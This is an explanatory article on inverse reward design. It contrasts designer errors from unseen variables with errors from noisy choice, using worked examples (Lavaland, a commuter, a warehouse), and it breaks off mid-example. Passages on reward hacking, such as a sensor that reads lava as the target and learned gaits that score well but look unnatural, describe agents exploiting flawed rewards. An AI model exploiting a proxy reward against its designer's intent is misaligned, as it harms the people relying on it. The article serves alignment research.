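# Partial observability and noisy choice as two sources of human error in inverse reward design

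## What is inverse reward design, and what does it assume about human error?

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring what a person wants an artificial agent to do from the reward function they wrote for it. A reward function gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and the agent searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *Inverse Reward Design* because people find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they want. An engineer tests a robot in a few situations, adjusts the scores until it behaves well in them, and then deploys it where it will meet other situations. Under IRD, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants and remains somewhat uncertain about what that evidence leaves open.

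How much a robot should doubt the reward function it is given, and which parts it should doubt, depends on why people get rewards wrong. One cause is partial observability, where the person decides without some variable that matters because it is hidden, they overlooked it, or they never thought of it. Another is noisy choice, where the person has the relevant facts and a settled preference but sometimes picks the worse option, though less often than the better one. An engineer who never thought of ice on the road can write the same reward function as one who thought of it but set the penalty carelessly, and a robot should draw different conclusions in the two cases. Researchers have seldom compared these errors within IRD itself, and most of the evidence comes from related methods that learn rewards from people's behaviour or ratings.

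Bad rewards are an everyday problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. When Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Language models now do some of this writing and revising, without removing the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and includes a small check in which two of the researchers watched the resulting behaviour. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned behaviours earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. (The paper also shortens "iterative reward design" to IRD, an unrelated use of the letters.)

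### Rewards, features and policies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their idea through an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. To write a reward, Alice describes the robot's behaviour with numerical features, which here are the number of steps, the number of those steps on grass, and whether the robot reaches the target. The reward for a whole route, or trajectory, is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose Alice gives 10 for reaching the target, −1 for every step and a further −2 for each step on grass. Six steps to the target along a dirt path earn 10 − 6 = 4, while a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass earns 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, so a robot that maximises this reward takes the path. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A planning or learning algorithm produces the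 policy from the reward function and a model of the terrain.

Alice's true reward is the function that scores outcomes as she actually values them, though she knows it only implicitly. The proxy reward is the function she writes down. She writes it with her development environment in mind, which contains dirt, grass and the target. The robot is then deployed in Hawaii, where it encounters lava. Her true reward has a large penalty for lava, but she didn't consider lava when she wrote the proxy, so the value the proxy assigns to it is arbitrary.

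IRD is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. As Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP, planning takes in a reward function and puts out a trajectory, and IRL does the reverse. IRD infers a reward function from another reward function, the proxy that Alice chose. This inference is possible because Alice settled on her proxy based on how the robot behaved in the development environment. The proxy is therefore good evidence about the behaviour she wants in that environment and poor evidence about anything else.

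### The 2017 model, step by step

The true reward has weights w, the proxy has weights v, and M is the development environment. The model needs a prediction of how the robot will behave in M if Alice gives it v. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward under v, so the robot mostly takes high-scoring trajectories. F(v) lists the average features of the robot's trajectories, such as the number of steps and the number of those steps on grass. The true reward that Alice can expect from writing v is w·F(v), the sum of these averages after each is multiplied by its true weight.

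A perfect designer would pick the proxy with the highest w·F(v). The designer in the model only tends that way:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β × w·F(v)) / Z(w)

The left side is the likelihood, the probability that a designer with true weights w and development environment M writes the proxy v. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the designer picks the better proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to one.

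Suppose Alice can choose between only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt path for a reward of 4 and one that sends it over the grass for a reward of 2. With β = 0, she picks either with probability one half. With β = 1, the odds for the better proxy are e² to 1, so she chooses it about 88% of the time. With β = 3, the odds are e⁶ to 1, and she almost always chooses it. Her errors are random, and when β is above 0, errors that lose more reward are less likely.

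Bayes' rule turns the likelihood round. The robot starts with a prior, P(w), which spreads probability over the rewards Alice might have in mind. After reading her proxy it holds a posterior:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w)

True rewards under which v was a sensible proxy to write gain probability, and the others lose it. M contains no lava, so the lava entry of F is zero for every proxy Alice could have written, and the lava weight drops out of the numerator and every term of Z(w). Two true rewards that differ only in their lava weight, −100 in one and +100 in the other, therefore have the same likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, so the robot learns nothing from the lava entry in Alice's proxy, whether it is −5, 0 or +3.

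The normalising constant, Z(w), is the hard part to compute because it sums exp(β × w·F(u)) over every proxy u that Alice could have written. Dividing by this sum means that a true reward is favoured only if the proxy Alice wrote does well under it compared with the others she could have written. Otherwise, a true reward that gives high scores to all trajectories would seem to explain any proxy well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way a listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

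The normalizing constant Z(w) differs from one candidate true reward w to the next, so it does not cancel as the constant does in many Bayesian calculations. It is a sum over possible proxy rewards, and each term requires solving a planning problem. The exact calculation is infeasible when the set of proxies is infinite or even just large. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by planning once for each proxy in a limited pool and reusing the resulting trajectories for every candidate true reward.

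The 2017 paper offers two approximations. The plainer one draws a finite sample of proxies and sums over those. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories in M, raised to the power β. Numerator and denominator then share the exponent, and the likelihood becomes

[exp(w·F(v)) / sum over trajectories of exp(w × features)]^β

The expression in brackets is the likelihood that maximum-entropy IRL would assign to a single demonstration with features F(v), and raising it to the power β is the same as multiplying β copies of it. So the robot works out how it would behave in M under Alice's proxy, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL. A larger β gives a sharper posterior, but all the demonstrations still take place in M, and none of them goes near lava.

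### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid, Lavaland, whose cells are dirt, grass, target or lava. The development map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers generated the proxies themselves, without a human designer. They compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that planned cautiously using the IRD posterior, computed by either approximation. For each, they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

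In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators for terrain, and the researchers drew the proxy at random. One condition included an indicator for lava but left lava out of the development map. The other modelled reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer never meant. The robot had two sensors, and both identified dirt, grass and target correctly in development. At test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Because the sensors had agreed in development, a true reward based on either one would explain the proxy equally well, so a cautious robot heads for terrain that both identify as the target.

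The remaining conditions removed the indicators, which is closer to how a real oversight happens. Each terrain produced a list of 50 numbers drawn from its own distribution, and the robot saw only those numbers. The intended scores were +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers used 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains to fit a linear formula that predicted these scores from the numbers. In the other, they built a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigned the score for that label. Both methods gave lava cells arbitrary scores because neither had been fitted to lava.

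The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot and were less prone to be drawn to the deceptive cells. The pattern was essentially the same with the linear formula as with ready-made indicators. The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It has to put every cell, even lava, into one of three familiar classes, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell on the map "target", and the literal robot drives to it. The IRD robots also did worse, because the inference had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that explained behaviour planned on the classified map, and also estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

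The experiment is a narrow test of human error. Alice's error is always that she failed to consider a terrain, and the robot always has a correct record of which terrains she did consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the planner and the approximation, but not how reliably Alice chooses.

### Why the robot has to plan cautiously

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive over it. Suppose the robot has three equally likely guesses about the extra value of a lava cell: −10, 0 and +10. One route to the target takes six steps and crosses a single lava cell, while a detour on dirt takes ten. Each step has a reward of −1. The guesses about lava average to zero, so the direct route scores −6, the detour scores −10, and the robot drives over the lava. Maximising expected reward is always the same as planning with the average of the posterior, so the spread of the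 guesses has no effect. Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that, as far as the robot knows, the strange terrain could just as plausibly be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

Risk-averse planning ranks each route by its worst case. The direct route now scores −16 and the detour still scores −10, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues implemented this by sampling sets of reward weights from the posterior and choosing the trajectory that does best under the least favourable set. The planner can pick that set once for the whole trajectory or afresh at every step. In a preliminary comparison, picking at every step was substantially more robust. Their explanation is that a small sample then needs only one pessimistic set for each terrain, whereas picking once requires a single set that is pessimistic about every terrain.

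Planning for the worst case also requires the guesses about the reward function to share a zero point. Adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory changes no behaviour, so the inference cannot determine the constant, and different guesses end up with different ones. These differences cancel in an average over enough samples, but the guess with the lowest constant can determine the minimum whatever the terrain. Hadfield-Menell recalled that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed totally for this reason, and that he took a long time to find out why. The solution is to choose a reference point that has the same reward under every guess. If the reference is the starting position, a robot with badly divergent guesses tries to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in the development environment, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour, and this choice worked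 best in Lavaland. Either way, someone has to decide in advance what the robot should do when it is uncertain.

This caution can also lose reward. If the unfamiliar cell in the example had been worth +10, the direct route would have earned 4, but the robot would still have taken the detour for −10. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a robot that avoids lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. One might object that a rational agent should maximise expected reward and account for its fear of catastrophe in the prior. Hadfield-Menell replied in the interview that the Gaussian prior they used was a convenience, that a better one would give more weight to disasters than to windfalls, and that risk aversion gets much of the benefit without anyone having to specify that prior in detail. Risk aversion is a reasonable heuristic for lava but a poor one where most unfamiliar things are harmless.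 The paper suggests using the posterior to ask the designer questions. In a related approach, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims for a learning algorithm that weakens its updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

### Where the two errors sit in the model

The 2017 model uses β to represent the designer's unreliability and omissions from M to represent what the designer did not consider. Lowering β makes the robot less sure of everything the proxy was evidence for, including how much Alice minds grass. Leaving lava out of M makes the robot wholly unsure about lava but no less sure about grass, whatever the value of β.

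Mindermann and colleagues give an example in which the designer makes no slip. Alice wants an agent to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 on price and sees the agent choose a $6 flight with a stop. She adds −5 for stops, and the agent then chooses the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best on offer, so she makes no further changes. She has forgotten overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one, and in the next market it buys a cheap overnight flight. Under IRD, the agent would at least remain uncertain about her view of overnight flights. It could not learn what her view is, since even a perfectly rational designer's proxy reveals only which behaviour is best in the development environment. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the agent offer Alice small sets of reward functions to choose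 from, selected so that answering requires a comparison she has not yet made.

All this depends on the robot having the right M. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell distinguished two readings of M. It can be the set of situations in which engineers tested the system, which is on record. Or it can be the situations the designer had in mind, which the robot would have to estimate. If it estimated them wrongly, it would mistake an oversight for a deliberate choice. He added that designers tend to pick test situations that bring out what they care about, rather than picking at random, and that the model doesn't use this information.

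Later versions of the method focus mainly on M. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, and assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. This assumption fits random slips better than something the designer overlooks every time. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) observe that engineers revise a reward whenever an unforeseen case turns up. Their robot speeds up this process by proposing the environments where the designer's choice of reward would reveal most about the true reward. In a simplified driving task, this improved behaviour in held-out environments more quickly. However, the robot can only propose environments from a fixed set, and He and Dragan warn that unanticipated failures remain if deployment differs drastically from that set.

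Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model of designer error relatively simple. It assumes, for example, that errors are independent, and they leave systematic errors and studies with human designers to future work. In one such study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to write rewards for a small grid game. The agent must quench its thirst before it can eat, and the true score counts the steps on which it is not hungry. When food and water were at adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were at opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for IRD's premise that a written reward is an observation and not a specification.

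However, most participants ranked the agent's states from best to worst and scored them accordingly, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which made the best policy to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Such errors are hard to attribute to a missing variable, because participants could see food, water, hunger and thirst, or to random slips, because the errors tended in the same direction.

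## How does failing to see a variable differ from choosing unreliably?

A commuter takes the ridge road to work on an icy morning and skids, although the valley road was clear. She may have known about the ice and preferred the valley road, but carelessly taken the wrong turning. Or she may have chosen the ridge road on purpose because she didn't know about the ice or didn't think of it. An observer can't tell these errors apart from a single morning, but they leave different patterns over many mornings. Noisy choice weakens the link between her values and her actions. Under partial observability, she may act on her values quite reliably, but she is responding to a situation that isn't the real one.

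### The Boltzmann model of choice

Researchers usually represent noisy choice with the Boltzmann model, which is the formula behind the IRD likelihood applied to any set of options:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Suppose that on a dry morning the ridge road is worth 3 to the commuter, the valley road 2 and the coast road 0. Her choices then depend on β as follows.

| β | Ridge road (worth 3) | Valley road (worth 2) | Coast road (worth 0) |
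|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

For any β above zero, she takes the best road most often. Only differences in value matter, so adding 10 to every road's value doesn't change how often she takes each one. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers therefore need a known reward function to estimate β, and that they commonly leave it at 1.

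The commuter can choose the best road less than half the time. If she had one road worth 3 and ten roads worth 2, then at β = 1 she would take one of the worse roads on 79% of mornings. Her predicted choices also depend on how the analyst counts options. Listing the two lanes of the valley road as separate options raises its share in the table from 26% to 41% at β = 1, though the road itself hasn't changed. The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection of this kind in 1960. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions it, but adds that the model has been widely useful in practice, for instance in explaining how people bet and where they look in advertisements.

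### What the noise stands for

The formula doesn't specify why the choices vary. The simplest explanation is a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, though the Boltzmann model is an odd description of pure slips because it makes errors rarer when more is at stake, and a finger doesn't slip less often when the buttons matter more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists an alternative in which the person errs with the same probability on every question. Under that model, a commuter with a 5% slip rate takes the wrong road on one morning in twenty, whether the mistake delays her by a minute or an hour.

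Another reading is limited computation. Working out which road is better takes effort, and the effort is hardly worth making when the roads are nearly equal. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises a derivation of this idea by Ortega and Braun. Their decision-maker starts out indifferent between the options and pays a cost for moving away from indifference. The cost is the relative entropy between the final choice probabilities and the initial ones, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If she maximises

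expected value − (1/β) × relative entropy

then her best policy is exactly the Boltzmann formula. A large β means that thinking is cheap. The noise is then a sensible economy, and it falls mainly on choices where little is at stake.

Random utility theory, an approach in economics associated with Daniel McFadden, attributes the apparent randomness of people's choices to what the analyst doesn't know. On some mornings the commuter drops a child at a school in the valley, and the analyst doesn't know about the child. Her choices look random to the analyst even though she never makes a mistake. If the part of each option's value that the analyst can't see varies independently according to a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices again have the Boltzmann frequencies. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from a careless person or from a careful person with private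 reasons, but only the careless person would want a robot to correct for her deviations.

Limits on thinking can produce systematic errors as well as random ones. A person with limited attention, for example, may save effort by ignoring the same thing every day, which makes the error systematic. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors in financial markets, attributes random errors to limits on thinking and systematic errors to biases, but this division doesn't hold up well. Only the pattern of choices can show whether an error is random, because limited resources can produce either kind.

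### Letting reliability vary

Using a single β also treats a person as equally reliable in every comparison. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) relaxes this assumption by giving each teacher a β that depends on which two behaviours the teacher is comparing. A driving instructor might have a high β for comparisons of parking and a low one for comparisons of fuel use.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each answer a person gives. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs from a language model and a reward model learns from their preferences. For each comparison, another language model estimates D, the probability that the person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

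β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold, k sets how sharply β falls around it, and the logistic function squeezes the result between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. A standard example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. The method gives these answers a low β, but keeps a high one for people who see the trap.

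Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, by default marking the biased answer as preferred three times in four. They report that models trained with the varying β chose unbiased answers more often, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. But lowering β can only discount a comparison. At β = 0 the comparison carries no information, and no positive β turns it into evidence for the answer the person rejected. Discounting systematic errors therefore helps only if enough sound comparisons remain.

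Depending on where β appears in the formula, it can produce the same choices as failing to see a variable. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state its own β and multiplies the state's cost by it before adding up the costs of a route. Suppose the ridge road takes three ordinary steps costing 1 each and one icy step costing 9, while the valley road takes six ordinary steps. With β = 1 throughout, the totals are 12 and 6, and the driver is much more likely to take the valley road. If β is 0 on ice, the icy step adds nothing, the totals become 3 and 6, and the driver takes the ridge road 95% of the time. Lerner meant the function to describe where people become less proficient, but here the driver behaves like someone who has not noticed the ice. A β that multiplies the difference between the total costs of two routes can't make the worse route more likely.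 Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments, so the paper leaves open whether people's choices fit the formula.

### Three ways to miss a variable

Partial observability takes several forms, which call for different models. In one, the ice is hidden round a bend, and a rational commuter weights each outcome by how likely she believes it is. If the ridge road is worth 3 when dry and −7 when icy, and she thinks ice has a 5% chance, the road is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−7) = 2.5 to her. She takes it because the valley road is always worth 2. If she thinks the chance of ice is above 10%, she should prefer the valley road. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a similar case, in which a person may walk towards a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

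A person's belief can also become wrong after she has seen the facts. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who search for a misplaced phone in unlikely places because their memory of where they left it has decayed. In the model, the memory of past observations changes over time, and the person recomputes her belief from the corrupted memory. She looks in the wrong room even though she reasons correctly from what she remembers.

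The ice may instead be in plain view while the commuter's attention is elsewhere. She then plans using a construal, a simplified version of the situation that leaves out some objects. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) represent a construal as the subset of objects that the person includes, and assume that she acts as if the others were not there. If the commuter's construal includes the bend and the oncoming cars but not the ice, she gives the ridge road its dry value of 3.

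Finally, she may never have imagined the variable, like Alice with her lava. A newcomer from a hot country who has never heard of black ice assigns it no probability, high or low, because she doesn't consider the possibility. She makes the same choice as the inattentive commuter. But the three kinds of commuter respond differently to help. One who is unsure about the ice has a reason to check the forecast. A frost warning on the dashboard will remind the inattentive one of something she knows, but it means nothing to the newcomer until someone explains it.

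### Both errors in one formula

People can of course miss a variable and choose unreliably at the same time. The combined model keeps β but changes the value that it multiplies. For a person with a belief b over the possible states s, it is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × sum over s of b(s) × value of a in s)

and for a person planning on a construal C, it is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a in C)

The models in Evans and colleagues and in Zhu and colleagues have the first form, though they use other letters for β. Evans and colleagues add a further error, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The table leaves out the coast road and gives the chance that the commuter takes the ridge road on a morning when it really is icy.

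| What she knows | Ridge compared with valley, as she values them | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the ice | −7 and 2 | 28.9% | 0.01% | almost never |
| She thinks ice has a 5% chance | 2.5 and 2 | 51.2% | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| She leaves ice out | 3 and 2 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

Choosing more reliably helps a commuter who sees the ice, but harms her if she has left it out of her assessment of the roads. So β measures how closely a person follows her own assessment, and a high β doesn't show that the assessment is right. If an analyst knows about the ice and assumes that she does too, no non-negative β will reproduce the bottom row, because the model never predicts that she takes the worse of two roads more than half the time.

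Noise can also enter earlier, in what the person notices. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated driver draws a construal at random, with better construals more likely, and then follows the best policy for it for the whole trip, so her driving is consistent within a trip but varies between trips.

### Value-guided construal

Why would anyone leave out something that is in plain view? Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people simplify because planning with every detail is expensive, and that they choose what to leave out sensibly. Their theory, value-guided construal, assigns each construal a worth:

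worth of C = true value of the plan made with C − number of items in C

A person plans using a simplified version of the situation, called a construal, but the plan's value depends on how it works out in the real situation. In their example of moving around a living room, a person who thinks about the coffee table and forgets the couch may plan to pull the table towards her and not realize that she will back into the couch. That collision lowers the construal's value. If the couch is in a far corner, leaving it out does no harm and gives her one less item to keep in mind, so the smaller construal is better.

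If the commuter's construal leaves out ice, she takes the ridge road, which is worth −7 on an icy morning. If it includes ice, she takes the valley road, which is worth 2, minus 1 for the effort of considering ice, for a total of 1. Under value-guided construal, she therefore notices the ice. If the icy ridge road were worth 1.5 instead, she would do better to ignore the ice, since noticing it would still yield only 1. She would then take the slightly worse road every icy morning to avoid the effort of thinking about ice.

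### How people simplified mazes

Ho and colleagues tested the theory on people recruited online, who steered a dot through mazes. Each maze was a grid of 11 by 11 cells with fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles that changed from trial to trial. Participants could see the whole maze, so any obstacle missing from their plans was missing because of attention. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible construals. The researchers calculated the worth of each construal by computing its best plan, scoring that plan in the real maze, and subtracting the number of obstacles the construal included. They assumed that the probability of a construal grows exponentially with its worth. To predict attention to each obstacle, they added up the probabilities of all the construals containing it. They registered these predictions before collecting the data.

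In the initial experiment, 161 participants navigated twelve mazes and then rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported greater awareness of the obstacles that were worth representing according to the theory. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ratings were 0.133 higher for each standard deviation increase in predicted attention. Ho and colleagues then made the obstacles disappear after the first move, so 162 new participants had to plan the whole route beforehand. The increase in ratings was 0.115 in that version, and 0.106 when the researchers stopped participants after two steps and asked about their awareness immediately.

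Awareness ratings rely on introspection, and people may just remember the obstacles they passed. Another experiment, with 156 participants, therefore used four mazes containing obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route. Half the participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to pick the correct one. An increase of one standard deviation in predicted attention nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

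Two control groups helped separate planning from looking and moving. One group saw the same patterns for just as long while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered. In the last two experiments, with 167 and 179 participants, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that were relevant according to the theory, and they looked at them for longer.

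The researchers compared value-guided construal with ten other explanations, including step-by-step search and simple distance. On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined statistical model worsened the fit the most or second most. It came second in the initial experiment, where the distance between an obstacle and the participant's path explained considerably more.

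This is good evidence that people plan using simplified versions of what they see, and that usefulness helps determine what those versions include. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because under the theory people mostly leave out what they can ignore without much harm to their plans, and the experiments measured awareness and memory rather than how much harm the omissions did.

Later work found that usefulness only partly explains which obstacles people are aware of. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from two of these experiments and ran a new one in person with eye tracking. Participants who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, including irrelevant ones, and less aware of obstacles far away. Value-guided construal does not predict this effect, which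 remained after the researchers controlled for the theory's predictions. Participants' awareness also matched the theory more closely when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the screen. Attention behaves somewhat like a spotlight, so people can miss an important object because of where it is.

### What the errors look like over many choices

The most natural way to tell the two errors apart is to raise the stakes. On a dry morning at β = 1, the noisy commuter choosing between the ridge and valley roads wrongly takes the valley road 27% of the time. Multiplying all the values by ten reduces this to 0.005%. The commuter who leaves out the ice does worse under the same change. Her chance of taking the icy ridge road rises from 73% to more than 99.99%, because the advantage she mistakenly sees in it is now ten times as large.

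The result depends on which stakes rise. If only the skid becomes more serious, so that the icy ridge road is worth −70, the commuter whose construal omits ice doesn't change her behavior. The commuter who gives ice a 5% chance now values the ridge road at −0.65 and takes it only 7% of the time, down from 62%. Higher stakes can therefore make a person more careful about a risk only if she considers it possible. The probability of a slip may also be fixed regardless of the stakes, so an error that persists at high stakes may still be random.

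Whether a person repeats an error is a better guide to whether the error is random. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who has three routes to work and takes the longer route A four days in a row, although B is best. Most observers would expect A again on the fifth day. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts B with as much confidence as on the first day. The model treats each choice as independent, so past mistakes contain no information about future ones.

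Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted a player's next action no better than chance. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories. It assumes that a person draws one policy, with better policies more likely, and then keeps to it. Using part of a game lasting under three minutes, it predicted the player's next actions nearly as well as a model trained on a separate collection of human games.

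So the errors of real players are not independent. A missing variable is one possible cause, but Laidlaw and Dragan also mention muscle memory and limited computation. Comparing people may help identify the cause, because commuters who all fail to see the same ice should make the same mistake, while commuters who have each drawn a habit at random should make different ones.

Under the Boltzmann model, the most frequent choice is the best one for any positive β, provided the model uses the person's real values. Leaving out a variable breaks this rule, as the bottom row of the second table shows. If the variable is only hidden, the most frequent choice can still be the best on average. For example, if ice forms on 5% of mornings and the commuter can't see it, the ridge road is the best choice on average, and her mistake on an icy morning is bad luck rather than bad judgment. Choosing wrongly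 most of the time also doesn't prove that a person is missing a variable. Evans and colleagues mention the person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who may know everything relevant about cigarettes.

More data averages out independent noise. With a 27% error rate, the chance that the commuter has taken the wrong road more often than the right one is about 5% after eleven dry mornings and below one in a million after 101. But the commuter who doesn't account for the ice takes the ridge road on about 73% of icy mornings however many the analyst records, and a longer record makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. A fixed habit doesn't average out within one person either, though it may across many people. This is a practical problem for IRD because a designer usually writes only a few proxies, often with the same development environment in mind. There is little repetition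 to average over, and any omission is likely to be in all of them.

### When attention follows the stakes

Raising the stakes does not always distinguish the two kinds of error, because attention can also respond to stakes. In the earlier case, the icy ridge road is worth 1.5 and the valley road 2. Ignoring the ice loses 0.5, less than the penalty of 1 for representing it, so the commuter ignores it. If the road values are multiplied by ten, ignoring the ice loses 5, so the commuter takes it into account and the error disappears, just as a noisy error would as stakes rise. Economists' models of rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of acquiring it, make the two kinds of error even harder to separate.

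The other signs still help distinguish inattention from noise here. At the lower stakes, the inattentive commuter errs in the same direction on most icy mornings, and she takes the worse road more often than any other. Boltzmann noise around her true values produces neither pattern.

Attention doesn't always follow the stakes, however. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias to the worth of a construal, so a driver may tend to ignore ice for reasons unrelated to the trip, such as having learned to drive in southern California. In their simulated world, reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, hitting a parked car brings a penalty of 100, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate bias, equivalent to an extra penalty of 10 for each patch of ice she represents, crosses one patch and avoids another. A driver with a bias of 100 crosses both and risks hitting the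 parked cars, because the stakes no longer outweigh her bias.

The idea that people notice what is worth noticing also raises a puzzle. To work out that ice is worth representing, the commuter would have to compare her plans with and without it, which means she would already have thought about ice. Ho and colleagues present their theory as a standard for judging people's construals and leave open how people find good ones. Perhaps experience or a quick glance gives a rough idea of what might matter. Neither helps with a danger the person has never imagined, so raising the stakes should reduce errors of that kind the least. The maze experiments can't show how strongly attention responds to the stakes, because Ho and colleagues did not set out to vary them. In the initial experiment, participants earned the same ten cents for every maze they finished in time.

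## How does the inferred reward go wrong when one error is taken for the other?

An analyst who models a person as a noisy chooser has only two ways to explain a choice that looks wrong. She can change the weights in the inferred reward so that the choice looks sensible, or she can lower β so that it looks largely random. If the person overlooked something, both explanations are false. Changing the weights gives an AI the wrong values, and lowering β discards what the choices reveal about everything the person did see. This is misspecification, the use of a model that cannot describe how the person decides. Two small calculations with invented numbers, one for choices and one for inverse reward design, illustrate how much damage it can do.

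### Scratched crates

Ben runs a warehouse and often chooses between two forklift routes, A and B. His true reward is +1 for each minute saved and −1 for each crate scratched. In case 1, A is a minute faster than B and scratches no more crates, so A is better by 1. In case 2, A is a minute faster but scratches two more crates, so A is worse by 1. An analyst fits the Boltzmann model to Ben's recorded choices and gives the resulting reward to an AI that will plan the routes.

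With two options, the Boltzmann formula makes the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equal to β times A's advantage over B, so the analyst can calculate this product from how often Ben takes A. Case 1 gives the weight on speed, and the difference between the cases gives the weight on damage. Both weights come out multiplied by β, but this doesn't affect an AI that just picks the better route, because its choice depends only on their ratio.

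| How Ben chooses | Takes A in case 1 | Takes A in case 2 | Inferred speed weight × β | Inferred damage weight × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the scratches, β = 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Never sees them, β = 2 | 88% | 88% | 2 | 0 |
| Sees them half the time, β = 2 | 88% | 50% | 2 | −1 |

In the top row, Ben is careless. He takes the worse route 38% of the time in both cases, but the analyst still recovers exactly the right ratio, one minute to one crate. The AI then plans better than Ben does, as people hope it will with this kind of learning.

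In the middle row, Ben is much more reliable, but he never sees the scratches because they are on the far side of the crates. He takes A equally often in both cases, so the analyst concludes that he doesn't care about damage. An AI given this reward would scratch a hundred crates if doing so saved a minute.

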